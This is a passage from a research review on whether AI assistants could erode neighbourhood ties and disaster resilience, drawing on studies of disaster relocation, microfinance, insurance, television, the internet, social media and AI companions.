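Survivors chose how to move, so those who got on well with their neighbours may have been keener to go with them. Comparing people with their own past doesn't remove this problem, because two equally sociable people may have had different plans for the next three years. The study suggests that a city can probably keep neighbours in contact by moving them together, but it provides much less evidence that this preserves trust.

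Group movers did not clearly recover better either. In *Six-year follow-up study of residential displacement and health outcomes* (2021), Hikichi, Aida and colleagues found that moving as a group was associated with more depressive symptoms after two and a half years, but not after five and a half. Individual movers had more trouble with everyday tasks and a higher risk of cognitive impairment at both points.

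A group move also affects the people who already live nearby. Gero, Aida and colleagues (2020) found in *Evaluation of Trust Within a Community After Survivor Relocation* that each extra relocated survivor within 100 metres raised by 8% the odds that a resident reported "much weaker" trust in people from their own area. But only 12 people gave that answer, and there was no sign of this pattern among the 61 who answered "weaker".

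Cities can also try to build new ties. In Ofunato, another town the tsunami struck, older residents ran a community centre that opened after the disaster. Lee, Aldrich and colleagues (2022), in *Social capital building interventions and self-reported post-disaster recovery in Ofunato, Japan*, surveyed over 1,000 people and found that active users reported better recovery of their families and neighbourhoods than similar people who didn't take part. However, people who join a community centre may also be more optimistic about how things are going.

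### Who pays for a well-organised neighbourhood

After Katrina, well-connected New Orleans neighbourhoods kept out "public bads", including trailers that FEMA, the US government's emergency agency, supplied for people whose homes were uninhabitable. Many residents agreed that the city needed the trailers, yet officials had to look for other sites while displaced people waited.

This is a problem for every study that compares neighbourhoods. Suppose district A, which has more social capital than district B, keeps out 50 trailers, which go to B or to nobody. A then recovers faster than B, and a researcher comparing the two will conclude that social capital speeds recovery, even if the city as a whole recovers more slowly.

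Money can move in the same way. When Hurricane Harvey flooded Houston in 2017, a church in wealthy River Oaks stopped supporting a low-income church so that it could help its own members. Aldrich and colleagues also cite a study of US counties between 1985 and 2015, which found that after heavy disaster damage, poverty rose more where bonding religious and civic organisations multiplied and fell where advocacy groups multiplied. For churches, the rise in poverty may have come first, since they often expand their work where people are getting poorer.

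People can also lack useful ties because others exclude them. For *From goods to goats*, Karki, Matthewman and Grayman (2022) interviewed survivors of the 2015 Nepal earthquake from groups that have long faced discrimination, including Dalits, who are at the bottom of the caste system. Aid met real needs, but schemes to support small businesses failed to reach the poorest households, and some policies widened existing gaps. Karki and colleagues point out that in any network only some people are allowed to belong, and only some are trusted.

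Hall, Wehling and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the role of community resilience and social capital on mental health*, reviewed 26 papers on disasters and epidemics. Trust, attachment and a belief in mutual help were consistently associated with better mental health, but socialising and taking part were not. Some studies linked participation to less depression, others found no difference, and one found more anxiety. In another, women had more depression in communities where participation was high, perhaps because others expected so much help from them.

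The result for trust may be overstated, because depressed people tend to judge their neighbours more harshly, and participants usually reported both their trust and their mental health themselves. Hall and colleagues didn't grade the quality of the studies, nearly all of which measured social capital differently. If AI does reduce everyday contact, it would first affect socialising and participation, which have the weakest evidence of a mental health benefit.

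### What disasters do to ties

Ties measured after a disaster may result from the recovery rather than cause it. Three studies in the review by Hall and colleagues tracked social capital through a disaster, and all three found some decline. In one, social capital fell after an earthquake in mountain communities, where landslides kept people away for longer, but rose in communities on flat land.

Surveys that rely on people's memories can wrongly suggest that trust rose after a disaster. In Iwanuma's second survey, 589 residents who had stayed in their homes said that their trust in local people had grown since the earthquake, and 73 said it had weakened. But when Hikichi and colleagues compared the answers from before and after, average trust in the city had barely changed, from 3.76 to 3.74 on a five-point scale.

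*Shock me like a hurricane* compared Louisiana with a statistical stand-in built from states that Katrina had missed, and found that the hurricane had no effect on its measure of social capital. However, a statewide average could miss a collapse in the Lower Ninth Ward. *Social capital and community resilience in disaster contexts* (Duque Monsalve, Valencia Londoño and colleagues, 2026) drew on interviews in three Colombian communities, two of which had suffered deadly flash floods. It found that disasters can weaken bonding ties, but that people rebuild from those that last.

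*The effect of adaptive capacity on resilience to the COVID-19 pandemic* (Khadka, 2024) cites one study that linked social capital to lower excess mortality in seven European countries, and another that found fewer deaths where people took part in civic life and had confidence in institutions. The likely reason is that people there followed the rules more willingly. Those rules mostly required people to keep apart, so the findings are evidence that trust in authorities helps, but they are weak evidence on whether close ties between neighbours do.

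### Is the link causal?

Reviewers tend to agree that social capital matters for recovery, but they struggle to say how much. *Practices Supporting Community Recovery and Healing from Climate-Related Disasters*, a systematic review, found 13 studies that called it a critical resource, but counting those opinions doesn't measure its effect. Australian Red Cross (2024) said there was too little quantitative evidence. In 2025, *Current evidence and future directions for social and societal resilience factors* still described research on factors such as community cohesion as very sparse, although there is plenty on support from family and friends.

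*Resilience in the Wake of Disaster* (Budría, Betancourt-Odio and Fonseca, 2025), one of the better recent studies, followed the same people in Australia for years before and after natural disasters. It found losses in well-being that sometimes lasted six or seven years. People with more social capital lost less of their sense of safety and had smaller declines in mental health. The study also tracked satisfaction with finances, but does not highlight a benefit from social capital there.

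This design gives good evidence about the disaster's effects but weaker evidence about the effects of social capital, which was not randomly assigned. People with many friends may also have better insurance, steadier jobs or a more cheerful temperament, any of which could reduce the harm they suffer.

Income can't fully explain recovery, because Mano was a working-class district and the Vietnamese community in New Orleans had little money. Differences in damage probably don't explain that community's return either. Residential stability is harder to rule out. People who own their homes or have lived in a place for 30 years know more of their neighbours, and they also have more to lose by leaving. Aldrich's listed controls for Tokyo don't include length of residence, and the case studies can't separate its effect from that of social ties.

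Social ties probably speed recovery to some extent, since the mechanisms are plausible and similar patterns appear in very different countries. The size of the effect is unknown and seems to depend on the kind of tie. Concern Worldwide analysed 194 academic articles and 66 reports from aid organisations and similar bodies, and concluded that bonding ties help mainly in the first response, while bridging and linking ties matter more later. Asking a chatbot instead of a neighbour how to fix a tap may therefore matter little for recovery. It would matter more if so few people on the street knew each other that nobody could form a residents' association when the council drew up its rebuilding plan.

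## How small favours keep ties alive, and what a substitute does to them

Neighbours get to know each other by taking in a parcel, borrowing a drill or asking which day the bins go out. Few do so to prepare for a disaster, but the tie may later lead one of them to carry the other down the stairs in a flood. An AI assistant can take away some of the everyday reasons for keeping up that tie. Economists have studied a similar change in villages where lenders and insurers began to offer what neighbours used to provide.

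### How ties form and last

A tie usually begins with repeated contact. *Weak ties and the value of social connections for autistic people* gives the example of commuters who nod to each other. Their tie takes almost no effort, but it can end when one of them changes trains.

Favours add reciprocity to a relationship. A man who borrows a ladder has to return it, and its owner can now ask him to feed the cat. Each of them also learns, at little risk, whether the other is reliable. Favours also give people a reason to speak. In *Talking to Strangers*, the psychologist Gillian Sandstrom puts awkward or forced conversation first among people's fears about talking to someone they don't know, but a person who needs help with a flooding kitchen already has something to say.

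Asking for help also means disclosing something. A woman who asks for a lift to hospital lets her neighbour know that she is ill and doesn't drive. Rescuers in Tohoku needed this kind of knowledge to fetch people in time. As people trust each other with more personal matters, acquaintances can become friends.

Mutual friends help to maintain a tie, because someone who lets down one friend risks losing the others they share. Banerjee, Breza and colleagues (2024), in *Changes in Social Network Structure*, mapped ties between households in 75 villages in Karnataka, India. About 12% of all pairs of households had a tie, but when two households had a contact in common, they had a tie with each other about 33% of the time. When one tie breaks, the ties around it may lose some of their support.

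### What a brief chat is worth

Sandstrom and a fellow psychologist, Elizabeth Dunn, tested whether even a minute's contact does people good. According to WNYC's *Why saying hello to strangers can be good for you*, they recruited 60 people outside a Starbucks in Vancouver and gave each a gift card. They randomly assigned some to smile, make eye contact and chat with the cashier, and the others to have their money ready and avoid unnecessary conversation. Michigan Public (2023) reports that a researcher who didn't know each person's instructions then gave them a questionnaire. *Is Efficiency Overrated?* (Sandstrom and Dunn, 2014) found that the people who chatted were in a better mood, perhaps because they felt a greater sense of belonging.

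Random assignment makes this fairly good evidence that a chat lifts people's mood for a few minutes, although each group had only about 30 people, and they may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. It doesn't show that a chat builds a tie, since nobody checked whether customer and cashier recognised each other a week later. The experiment changed how people behaved on an errand they were already running, whereas a substitute that removes the errand also removes the chance to chat.

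In another study, participants used clickers to count every interaction for six days. They were happier on days when they dealt with more acquaintances than usual (Sandstrom and Dunn, 2014, *Social Interactions and Well-Being*). A sociable temperament can't explain that, but people may talk more on days when they already feel good.

Sandstrom's doctoral thesis, *Social interactions and well-being*, included a trial that could separate the two. Participants told to increase their contact with acquaintances for ten days reported more "flourishing" and a somewhat larger drop in loneliness than a control group. But Sandstrom found no broad change in happiness or belonging. The enjoyment people get from weak ties seems to be real but modest, so many of these ties may also depend on being useful.

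### A model of one tie

Suppose that a person keeps up a tie only if its benefits at least cover its upkeep:

e + h + pd ≥ c

- **e** is the enjoyment the tie brings.
- **h** is the everyday help it brings.
- **p** is the chance of a disaster, and **d** is the value of the help the tie would bring in one.
- **c** is the upkeep, such as time, effort and favours owed in return.

The following numbers are invented. With e = 5, h = 7 and pd = 2, the tie is worth 14. Upkeep is 10, so the person keeps it. Then an AI assistant takes over most of the everyday help, and h falls to 2. The tie is now worth 9, less than its upkeep, so it lapses.

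Dropping the tie can be a reasonable choice. If a free assistant supplies the 5 units of help that the neighbour used to, the person who drops the tie ends up with 5 units. Keeping it would leave them with 4 (5 from the assistant plus 9 from the tie, minus 10 for upkeep), the same as before they had the assistant.

But suppose the tie was also worth 3 to someone else, such as a woman downstairs who hears about burst pipes and evacuation orders through it. The total benefit was then 7 before the assistant arrived (4 + 3) and is 5 once the tie has gone. The person gains 1, but the woman loses 3. Economists call her loss an externality because it falls on someone who had no part in the decision. A much better assistant could still raise the total, but by less than if the tie had survived.

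People may also misjudge how much a tie matters to the other person. In research by Amit Kumar and Nicholas Epley, described in Lab Manager, people who did someone a small kindness underestimated how much it meant to the recipient. A man who stops dropping in on his neighbour may not realise how much his visits meant to her.

In the example, everyday help also protects people who never think about disasters. They would count pd as 0 but would still have kept the original tie, because 5 + 7 is more than 10. Once h falls to 2, their total is only 7, so they give up the tie and, without realising it, the protection it gave them in a disaster.

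The ties most at risk are therefore useful ones that people don't much enjoy. If e were 9 instead of 5, the tie would easily survive the same loss of help. A substitute could end many of the acquaintanceships on a street while leaving most friendships intact.

The model is crude, since few people calculate the value of their friendships like this, and habit or affection may keep a tie going long after it stops being useful. A tie also needs both people to want it, so it can lapse even when one of them would still gain from it.

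### Why it matters who loses a tie

In a second invented example, someone trapped at home has k contacts nearby. Each would come to help with probability 0.3, regardless of what the others do. The chance that at least one comes is 1 − 0.7<sup>k</sup>.

The chance is 83% with five contacts and 76% with four, but 51% with two and 30% with one. Losing one contact lowers the chance by about three times as many percentage points for the isolated person as for the well-connected one. A survey that found an average loss of half a tie per person would not show this difference. The difference could matter for AI because people with few close relationships were the most likely in the Elon survey to consider AI a friend.

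The assumption that contacts act independently is doubtful, because one flood can stop everyone on the street. Suppose the street is passable half the time, and each contact comes with probability 0.6 when it is and never when it isn't. Each contact's overall chance of coming is still 0.3, but the chance that at least one comes is now 49% with five or four contacts, 42% with two and 30% with one. Extra contacts add less than they would if contacts acted independently, but losing one still reduces the chance of help much more for a person with two contacts than for a person with five.

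Contacts can also influence each other, since one may ring the others, or each may assume that somebody else has already gone. People with no contacts may still get help. Van Lange and Columbus (2021) report that most people will help a stranger in urgent need, even at great sacrifice to themselves. But a stranger must first know that someone is in trouble, which was the difficulty in the Chicago heat wave.

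### When microfinance reached the villages

The villages in Karnataka provide a test of what happens to ties when a substitute arrives. In 2006 a lender planned to offer microfinance (small loans to poor households) in all 75 of them. It had entered 43 by 2010, when a crisis in the industry stopped its expansion. Banerjee and colleagues surveyed the villages in 2006 and 2012, asking whom people visited, prayed with, borrowed from and went to for advice, among other kinds of contact.

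Villages that got microfinance lost more ties between households than those that didn't. The share of household pairs with a tie fell by about 1.3 percentage points more, or about 11% of its usual level.

The lender had chosen which villages to enter first, so those villages might have differed from the rest in other ways. A second lender, in the city of Hyderabad, avoided this problem by randomly choosing 52 of 104 neighbourhoods to enter two years before the others. All lending there stopped in 2010, yet in 2012 people in the early neighbourhoods still had about a fifth fewer ties than people in the later ones. Neither overall result quite meets the usual standard of statistical significance (p is about 0.08 in Karnataka and 0.06 in Hyderabad), but the results from the two settings are in the same direction.

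Households that were unlikely to borrow, for instance because they had no woman of eligible age, also lost ties. Banerjee and colleagues identified these households with a statistical model. In Karnataka, 48% of the ties between them lasted from 2006 to 2012 in villages without microfinance, compared with about 42% in villages with it (p = 0.002). Fewer than a fifth of households in the microfinance villages took loans, so if only borrowers' ties had suffered, borrowers would have had to lose nearly half of them.

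Ties based on advice declined about as much as ties based on lending and borrowing, even though a loan cannot replace advice. If AI has a similar effect, a person who stops asking a neighbour about boilers might also lose the neighbour who would have lent them a ladder.

Banerjee and colleagues explain the pattern by imagining a town square or tea shop. People go there to see friends, but they can't choose who else turns up. Two friends keep their tie only if they meet, and the chance of that is one person's effort multiplied by the other's. If each makes an effort of 0.9, for example, their tie lasts from one period to the next with probability 0.81. If one of them takes out a loan and cuts back to 0.7, the probability falls to 0.63. If the other then finds the tea shop less worthwhile and also cuts back to 0.7, it falls to 0.49. Two people who never wanted a loan can lose touch in the same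 way, because both go to the tea shop less often once the borrowers do.

The people left out also had less protection when their income fell. When it dropped by 100 rupees, unlikely borrowers cut their non-food spending by about 13 rupees in Hyderabad's early-entry neighbourhoods, compared with about 6 in the late-entry ones. Likely borrowers showed no clear change. Banerjee and colleagues don't attribute all of this to lost ties, since borrowers may have become less willing to help the poor.

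The evidence has other weaknesses. In Karnataka, the statistical model classed far fewer households as likely borrowers in the microfinance villages than in the other villages, although a simpler classification without that imbalance gave similar results. In Hyderabad, nobody surveyed ties before the loans, and Banerjee and colleagues had to estimate who was tied to whom from questions such as how many government employees a person knew.

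The Hyderabad results also conflict on one point. Likely borrowers in the early neighbourhoods reported an average of about half a tie more for advice and company than similar people elsewhere. Borrowers may have got to know each other at their lender's meetings, and a chatbot doesn't bring its users together in this way.

Microfinance may be more disruptive than AI in other ways. Weekly repayments can leave borrowers with nothing to lend their friends, and in a poor village a loan from a neighbour matters far more than advice about a dripping tap. The Indian evidence makes it plausible that AI use could affect the ties of people who don't use AI, but it can't show how large the effect would be.

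### Does insurance crowd out mutual help?

Insurance is a closer match for the help that neighbours give in a crisis, and studies of its effects disagree. Strupat and Klohn (2018), in *Crowding out of solidarity?*, examined Ghana's national health insurance scheme and found that people spent less of their own money on care but also gave and received less informal help. That drop in help doesn't prove that ties weakened, though, because a brother who no longer has to pay the hospital bill may visit just as often.

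For *Formal insurance and the dynamics of social capital*, Cecchi, Duchoslav and Bulte had villagers in Uganda play a game in which they could contribute money to a common pot. After insurance arrived, people who bought it contributed as much as before, but the uninsured gave less. As in Karnataka, some of the damage was among people who hadn't taken up the new service. However, the game used researchers' money, so it is weak evidence of what people do for a sick neighbour.

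*Does Index Insurance Crowd In or Crowd Out Informal Risk Sharing?*, a study of herders in southern Ethiopia, found that buying insurance had no significant effect on their willingness to help others. It found weak evidence that herders were more willing to help someone who was insured, perhaps because that person could return the favour. However, both findings are based on herders' answers about hypothetical gifts.

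Whether people suffer a loss together or separately may matter. Freudenreich, Ibanez and colleagues ran a similar game in rural Mexico for *Formal insurance, risk sharing, and the dynamics of other-regarding preferences*. Insurance reduced gifts and trust when a loss struck everyone together. When losses struck people separately, they couldn't confirm the effect they expected. Disasters are shared losses, so the result suggests that insurance could weaken mutual help after a flood.

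Insurance is also most useful when losses are shared. Will, Groeneveld and colleagues (2021), in *Informal risk-sharing between smallholders may be threatened by formal insurance*, simulated 50 farming households over 50 years. When misfortunes such as illness struck households separately, those without insurance could fare worse once others had bought it, even if the insured stayed willing to help, because premiums left the insured with less to give. When a drought or flood hit many households at once, insurance became a valuable addition to informal help.

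In the model of a single tie, insurance replaces some of the help a neighbour would give in a disaster (d) as well as everyday help (h), since an insurer still pays out after a flood. An AI assistant mostly replaces everyday help, such as advice, and can't carry anyone downstairs. If the tie lapses, the assistant therefore leaves a larger gap in disaster help than insurance does.

### The case that a substitute helps friendship

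Repeated requests for help can also strain a tie. A nephew who is good with computers may start avoiding an uncle who keeps asking for help with his printer. If the uncle asks a chatbot instead, the two can talk about football, and the nephew is more willing to help when his uncle really needs him.

Evidence from rural Ghana suggests that requests for help can become a burden. *Altruism, Insurance, And Costly Solidarity Commitments* describes an experiment that gave households cash every other month for a year, sometimes in public and sometimes in private. The results fit a model in which people give partly out of kindness and partly under social pressure. In this model, private windfalls may let people direct more of their help to those who are poorer, and too large a network can overwhelm even a generous person, who then stops giving altogether.

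In the model of a single tie, fewer requests mean lower upkeep. Suppose the assistant cuts h from 7 to 2, as before, but also cuts upkeep, c, from 10 to 7. The tie survives because it is worth 9 and its upkeep is 7. Upkeep has to fall by only 1 unit to save the tie. People who spend the saved time with each other may also enjoy the tie more.

Studies of savings accounts provide some support for this view. Banerjee and colleagues cite a randomised study in Nepal in which people given accounts were less likely to lose existing ties and more likely to form ties with people without accounts. In Kenya, access to savings accounts increased gifts and loans between households. But the savings may have made people better able to help, rather than freeing them from requests. *Experimenting with Networks* (2025) also notes that the Nepal study covered fewer villages than the Indian one, so it relied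 more on assumptions about how ties form.

A substitute can also be most valuable to people who have nobody to ask for help. In rural Kenya, *Health insurance, a friend in need?* found that households with little access to informal help cut their other spending by about 25% after an illness if they were uninsured, but didn't have to if they had insurance. A chatbot might likewise help a newcomer who has no local ties for it to weaken.

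The two accounts make different predictions about AI:

| What a study could measure | If the substitute weakens ties | If it relieves them |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests between neighbours | Fall | Fall |
| Other contact, such as visits and chats | Falls or stays the same | Rises |
| Ties kept up mainly for practical help | Lapse | Survive, with less resentment |
| Ties of people who don't use AI | Weaken too | Hold steady or grow |
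| Willingness to help in an emergency | Falls | Holds steady or rises |

Both accounts predict fewer everyday requests, so a study can't distinguish between them only by showing that people ask AI instead of their neighbours. It would also have to record whether those neighbours still stop to talk.

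## What television, the internet and social media did to local ties

Television gave people a reason to stay at home long before they could ask chatbots for help, and researchers have had decades to study whether it and later technologies weakened ties between neighbours. Most of their studies test whether these technologies displace time spent with other people, so they bear on the contact link, though some also measured trust and participation in groups.

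### Television in America

The political scientist Robert Putnam (1995), in *Tuning In, Tuning Out*, blamed television for much of the decline in American social capital. *The strange death of civic America*, his newspaper version of the argument, used surveys from 1965, 1975 and 1985 in which people recorded everything they did in a day. Time spent socialising informally had fallen by perhaps a quarter since 1965, and time spent on clubs and organisations by about half. The timing seemed to fit, because television had spread from about 10% of American homes in 1950 to about 90% by 1959.

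Timing alone is weak evidence, because much else changed in those decades. Heavy viewers may also have other reasons to stay at home, such as poor health. A reply in The American Prospect's *Unsolved Mysteries* (2001) disputed the decline itself, arguing that it would look less striking with better measures of participation. *Do Television and Radio Destroy Social Capital?* (Olken, 2009) points out that Putnam's later book *Bowling Alone* relied on a single study of three isolated Canadian communities for its causal evidence.

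### Television behind the mountains of Java

Olken found a better test in rural Java, where mountains block television signals. A village with a clear line of sight to a city's transmitters could receive more channels than a similar village behind a ridge. He compared 584 villages with others in the same district, adjusting for elevation, distance from town and the number of groups each area had in 1990, before private television arrived. The average village had 179 groups, or one for every 15 adults.

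With each extra channel, people spent about 14 more minutes a day on television and radio. There were also about 7% fewer groups per adult, and attendance at meetings per adult was about 11% lower. The largest fall was in neighbourhood associations, school committees and the work parties in which villagers repair shared roads and buildings. Savings clubs, whose members pay into a pot and take turns to collect it, fell by 14%. Religious groups showed no clear change.

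Villagers didn't make up for this by visiting each other more. If anything, they visited less, especially when one of the households had no television. Olken suggests that families with more to watch preferred to stay in. As in the villages that microfinance reached, people who didn't have the new thing seem to have lost contact too.

Missed meetings account for very little of the extra time spent on television and radio. Fourteen more minutes a day adds up to almost 22 hours over three months, during which the average adult went to about one fewer meeting. Even a three-hour meeting would be only a seventh of that time. Most of the rest must have come from other activities or been spent listening to the radio while doing something else. Hours spent with a technology are therefore a poor guide to how much contact people lose. Even a small loss of time can close a savings club if it keeps home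 two members the club depends on.

Trust also fell. On average, 52% of people said they could trust others in their village, and that share fell by 5.3 percentage points with each extra channel. People from the same neighbourhood are the most likely to dig someone out of a collapsed house. Trust in them averaged 71% and fell by only 1.2 points, which could be due to chance.

Olken also checked whether villages with fewer groups managed their affairs worse. Every village was building a road, and engineers dug into the finished roads to work out how much money had gone missing. With each extra channel, attendance at public meetings about the road was 3% lower, but just as many people spoke and no more money disappeared. A community can evidently lose some participation without doing worse at a shared task, at least when that task is a road with outside funding and formal accounts. Olken warns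 that television could have affected the result in other ways.

Olken's second test used the spread of private television across Indonesia after 1993. Each new channel cut the share of people taking part in any group by 2.4 percentage points, from an average of 54%. When Olken used only the differences in reception caused by mountains, the fall was 8 points. The gap between those estimates makes the size of the effect uncertain. The national data also relied on village heads' reports of which channels people could receive. When Olken used those reports for the Javanese villages, extra channels had no clear effect on either viewing or group participation. The Javanese survey is stronger evidence, although it can't separate the effects of television and radio, because places with good reception of one usually had good reception of the other.

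### The early internet in Pittsburgh

Unlike television, the internet lets neighbours send each other messages, so many people expected it to be better for social life. In 1995 and 1996, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave computers and internet access to families in Pittsburgh. Kraut, Patterson and colleagues (1998), in *Internet paradox*, followed 169 members of these families through their first one to two years online. Heavier users talked less with their families and lost more of their social circle, both near and far. They also became lonelier and showed more symptoms of depression. These results seemed paradoxical because people used the internet mainly to communicate.

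The study's effects were much less dramatic than the New York Times's front-page headline, "Sad, Lonely World Discovered in Cyberspace", suggested. The average person's nearby social network shrank from 24 people to 23, according to the reference publisher ABC-CLIO. The study had no comparison group without the internet, so even that loss may have had other causes. Many of the families had joined through high-school journalism programmes, and teenagers who leave school often lose touch with classmates anyway.

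Most of the harm then faded. Kraut and colleagues (2002), in *Internet Paradox Revisited*, went back to 208 people from the wider project after two to three years. Heavier use was still linked with stress, but it no longer predicted a smaller social circle or less talk within the family. It had predicted more symptoms of depression in the first period, but it predicted fewer in the second.

The team also followed more than 400 people in the Pittsburgh area who had recently bought a computer or a television. Kiesler, Kraut and colleagues report in *Internet Evolution and Social Impact* that they tried to run a true experiment by offering free internet access to half the households that had bought a computer and giving the others $225. Within six months, 84% of the households without the free offer had gone online, compared with 94% of those with it, so the team had to compare heavier and lighter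 users instead. Researchers who want a comparison group without AI may have the same trouble.

The table gives the results for 1998 and 1999. Each figure is the change, in SD, that went with one SD more internet use.

| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Size of local social circle | +0.12 |
| Size of distant social circle | +0.15 |
| Face-to-face contact with friends and family | +0.09 |
| Involvement in the community | +0.03 (may be chance) |
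| Knowledge of Pittsburgh affairs | −0.03 |
| Wish to stay in the Pittsburgh area | −0.13 |

Heavier internet users gained local contacts and saw people in person more, but they became less attached to where they lived. That matters in a disaster if they then move away. The effects are small, however, and people already thinking of leaving may have gone online to look for jobs and flats elsewhere.

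As households in this sample gained internet access, the only home activity that declined overall was watching television. An evening online may do little harm to local ties if people would otherwise have spent it watching television. In an interview with the Markle Foundation, Kraut suggested that the problem might be less what people found online than what they gave up for it.

The results may have changed because more of the people users knew had come online. In 1995 few of the families' friends and relatives had internet access, so the families often spent their time online with strangers. By 1998 the number of Americans with home access had more than quadrupled, and people could write to those they already knew. The first families had also had time to get used to the internet, but that can't explain the good results among the newer users. However, the newer users had bought their own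 equipment and may have differed from the first group in other ways.

Outgoing people who used the internet more became less lonely and more involved in their communities, while shy people who used it more tended to become lonelier. Kiesler and colleagues call this "rich get richer". An average gain could therefore hide losses among the people with the fewest contacts.

### A suburb with its own network

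Around the same time, a new suburb near Toronto offered a test of what happens when a network connects neighbours. A group of companies had promised every home in "Netville" a fast local network with an email list for residents, but connected only 64 of the 109 houses. In *Neighboring in Netville* (2003), Keith Hampton and Barry Wellman compared residents who had a connection with those who didn't. The connected residents recognised about three times as many neighbours, talked with about twice as many, and had exchanged home visits with about one and a half times as many.

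The biggest difference was in the weakest ties, as one would expect from a mailing list. Hampton concludes in *Grieving for a Lost Network* that only weak ties grew in Netville. These ties can still be useful. Residents used the list to organise complaints about faults in their new houses, much as neighbours on a flooded street might organise to get their electricity back.

Connections were not assigned at random, and the sample was small. Everyone had also just moved in, so they had more neighbours left to meet than people in an established neighbourhood do. But the gap is large, and sociable families seem unlikely to have got most of the connections by chance. Larger surveys by the Pew Research Center also found that most uses of the internet and mobile phones went with stronger neighbourhood networks, although these surveys can't show which came first.

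### Broadband in Germany and Britain

Broadband brought video, games and shopping as well as messages, so it could take people away from each other more than slow connections had. Economists in Germany and Britain used quirks of the telephone network to test this and reached different conclusions.

*Surfing Alone?*, by Bauernschuster, Falck and Woessmann, makes use of a mistake in the building of East Germany's telephone network. After reunification, the state telephone company laid modern optical lines in 213 areas, serving about 11% of East German households. The lines worked well for phone calls but turned out to be incompatible with DSL, the technology that later carried most German broadband. As a result, many people in these areas were stuck with slow connections for reasons unrelated to how sociable they were.

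The researchers first compared changes in people's habits nationwide between 2001 and 2008. Those who got broadband improved slightly more, by about 0.05 standard deviations, on an index of social capital that combined going out, seeing friends and relatives, volunteering and politics. When the researchers used the mistaken lines instead, the estimated effect on the index was again positive but imprecise. Deutsche Telekom, which sells broadband, partly funded the research.

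*Broadband internet and social capital* (Geraci, Nardotto and colleagues, 2022) compared British homes by the length of their telephone wire to the local exchange. Wire length did not affect the quality of phone calls, but early broadband was slower over longer wires. The team's summary of an earlier version, *Did the Internet Displace Social Capital?* (Institute for Family Studies), reports that after broadband arrived, people near the exchange became less active in civic and political life than people further away. According to the Guardian's report on the published study, involvement with political parties fell 19% for every 1.8 km closer to the exchange, and volunteering for social care fell more than 10%.

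| Outcome | Germany, change from 2001 to 2008 | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting friends | No clear change | No clear change |
| Cinema, concerts and theatre | Rose | Fell |
| Volunteering and civic groups | Rose | Fell |
| Taking part in politics | No clear change | Fell |

The studies agree about friends, but they offer less reassurance about neighbours. The German question grouped visits from neighbours with those from friends, relatives and acquaintances, so someone who replaced visits from neighbours with visits from old schoolmates across town would give the same answer.

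Different measures can't explain the rest of the disagreement between the German and British studies, because they conflict even on trips to the cinema. The German data stop in 2009, when few Germans had smartphones, while the published British data run to 2017. But an earlier version of the British study had already found a decline using a survey that ended around 2009.

The difference in method probably explains more of the gap between the German and British results. The German table entries come from people who chose to get broadband, and other things in their lives may have changed at the same time. For example, a better job may have paid for both broadband and concert tickets. The British comparison avoids most of this problem because people rarely choose a house for the length of its phone wire. The German comparison based on the mistaken lines avoids it too, but its estimates are so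 imprecise that it could easily have missed a fall in volunteering as large as the one in Britain.

However, British telephone exchanges tend to stand near town centres, so cinemas or clubs that closed there for other reasons could have distorted the results. The effect may also differ between places. Bauernschuster and colleagues found no fall in voter turnout in East Germany, but they cite other research in which the internet reduced turnout in West Germany and Italy. On balance, the British study is better evidence of how broadband affected associations, and it suggests some harm.

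### Giving up Facebook and Instagram

Social media puts friends' messages and strangers' videos in the same feed. Because it is easy to switch off, researchers can run deactivation experiments, which nobody managed with home internet access. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues recruited 2,743 American Facebook users before the 2018 midterm elections. Among those willing to leave Facebook for a modest payment, they randomly chose some to do so for four weeks.

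People who left the platform gained about an hour a day. They spent some of it with friends and family and some watching television alone, and they also used other social media less. This is the most direct evidence that a digital service can displace time with people, although it doesn't show whether those friends and relatives lived nearby.

Mood improved slightly, by about 0.09 SD on a measure of well-being. A larger study published in 2026, *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, covered more than 35,000 users before the 2020 election and found smaller benefits. People who left Facebook for six weeks improved by 0.06 SD compared with people who left for one week. The same comparison for Instagram showed an improvement of 0.04 SD. A better mood may make someone more willing to chat with neighbors, but mood is not a measure of local ties.

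Leaving social media had mixed civic effects. In 2018, people who left Facebook knew less about the news and held less polarised views. In 2020, leaving Facebook or Instagram reduced political participation, mainly online, and had almost no effect on polarisation or turnout. These outcomes concern national politics, and people who sign fewer petitions may still attend residents' meetings.

Each participant also left while nearly all their friends stayed, so neither experiment shows whether neighbors who share news in a Facebook group would go back to talking in person if everyone left.

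### People or content

Close relationships have held up fairly well. Broadband had no clear effect on meetings with friends in either country, and most of the early harm in Pittsburgh disappeared. Organised groups suffered more, in Java and in Britain. Friends can usually reschedule, but a committee meets at a set time and may fold if too few people come. If AI had a similar effect, it might do less damage in the first hours of a disaster than during the recovery, when residents need somebody to organise them and deal with officials.

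Whether a technology connects people or supplies them with content also seems to matter. Television supplies content, and groups shrank where there was more television. Netville's email list connected neighbours, and they got to know each other. In Pittsburgh, the internet appears to have become more useful socially once people's friends had joined. This account is plausible, but it rests on a handful of studies from very different places. When Kiesler and colleagues accounted for what participants said they used the internet for, the overall results hardly changed.

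A chatbot isn't quite like television or email. It replies, unlike a television, so it may satisfy some of the desire for conversation that used to send people out of the house. But emailing a friend in 1998 could at least keep the friendship going, while talking to a chatbot doesn't involve another person who might later knock on the door.

That difference also gives less reason to expect that any early harm from AI will fade, as the internet's did in Pittsburgh. The internet's effects probably improved there because each new user was one more person to write to. When a neighbour starts using a chatbot, yours doesn't make that neighbour any easier to reach. People may still learn to use AI in ways that suit their social lives. A deactivation experiment with AI is a more direct test than any comparison with Facebook.

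Earlier technologies are an even poorer guide to whether people will turn to AI instead of neighbors for practical help. Television couldn't give people advice on demand about a dripping tap. Search engines and online videos could, but the broadband studies measured how often people met, volunteered or went out, not how often they borrowed a wrench or asked a neighbor to take a look.

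## Whether AI companions relieve loneliness in experiments

Loneliness is the unpleasant feeling of lacking the company one wants, and it can push people to seek that company. A lonely widow, for example, may finally accept an invitation from the couple next door. If a chatbot eases her loneliness, it could either strengthen or weaken her local ties.

A lonely person who feels better after talking to an AI companion may turn down invitations, and after a while people may stop inviting her. Or she may feel well enough to accept. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, cite research suggesting that people who are lonely for a long time come to distrust others and become less interested in meeting them, so relief might help them approach people. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, calls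 this kind of support a "secure base", the psychologists' term for a relationship that gives someone the confidence to go out and try things.

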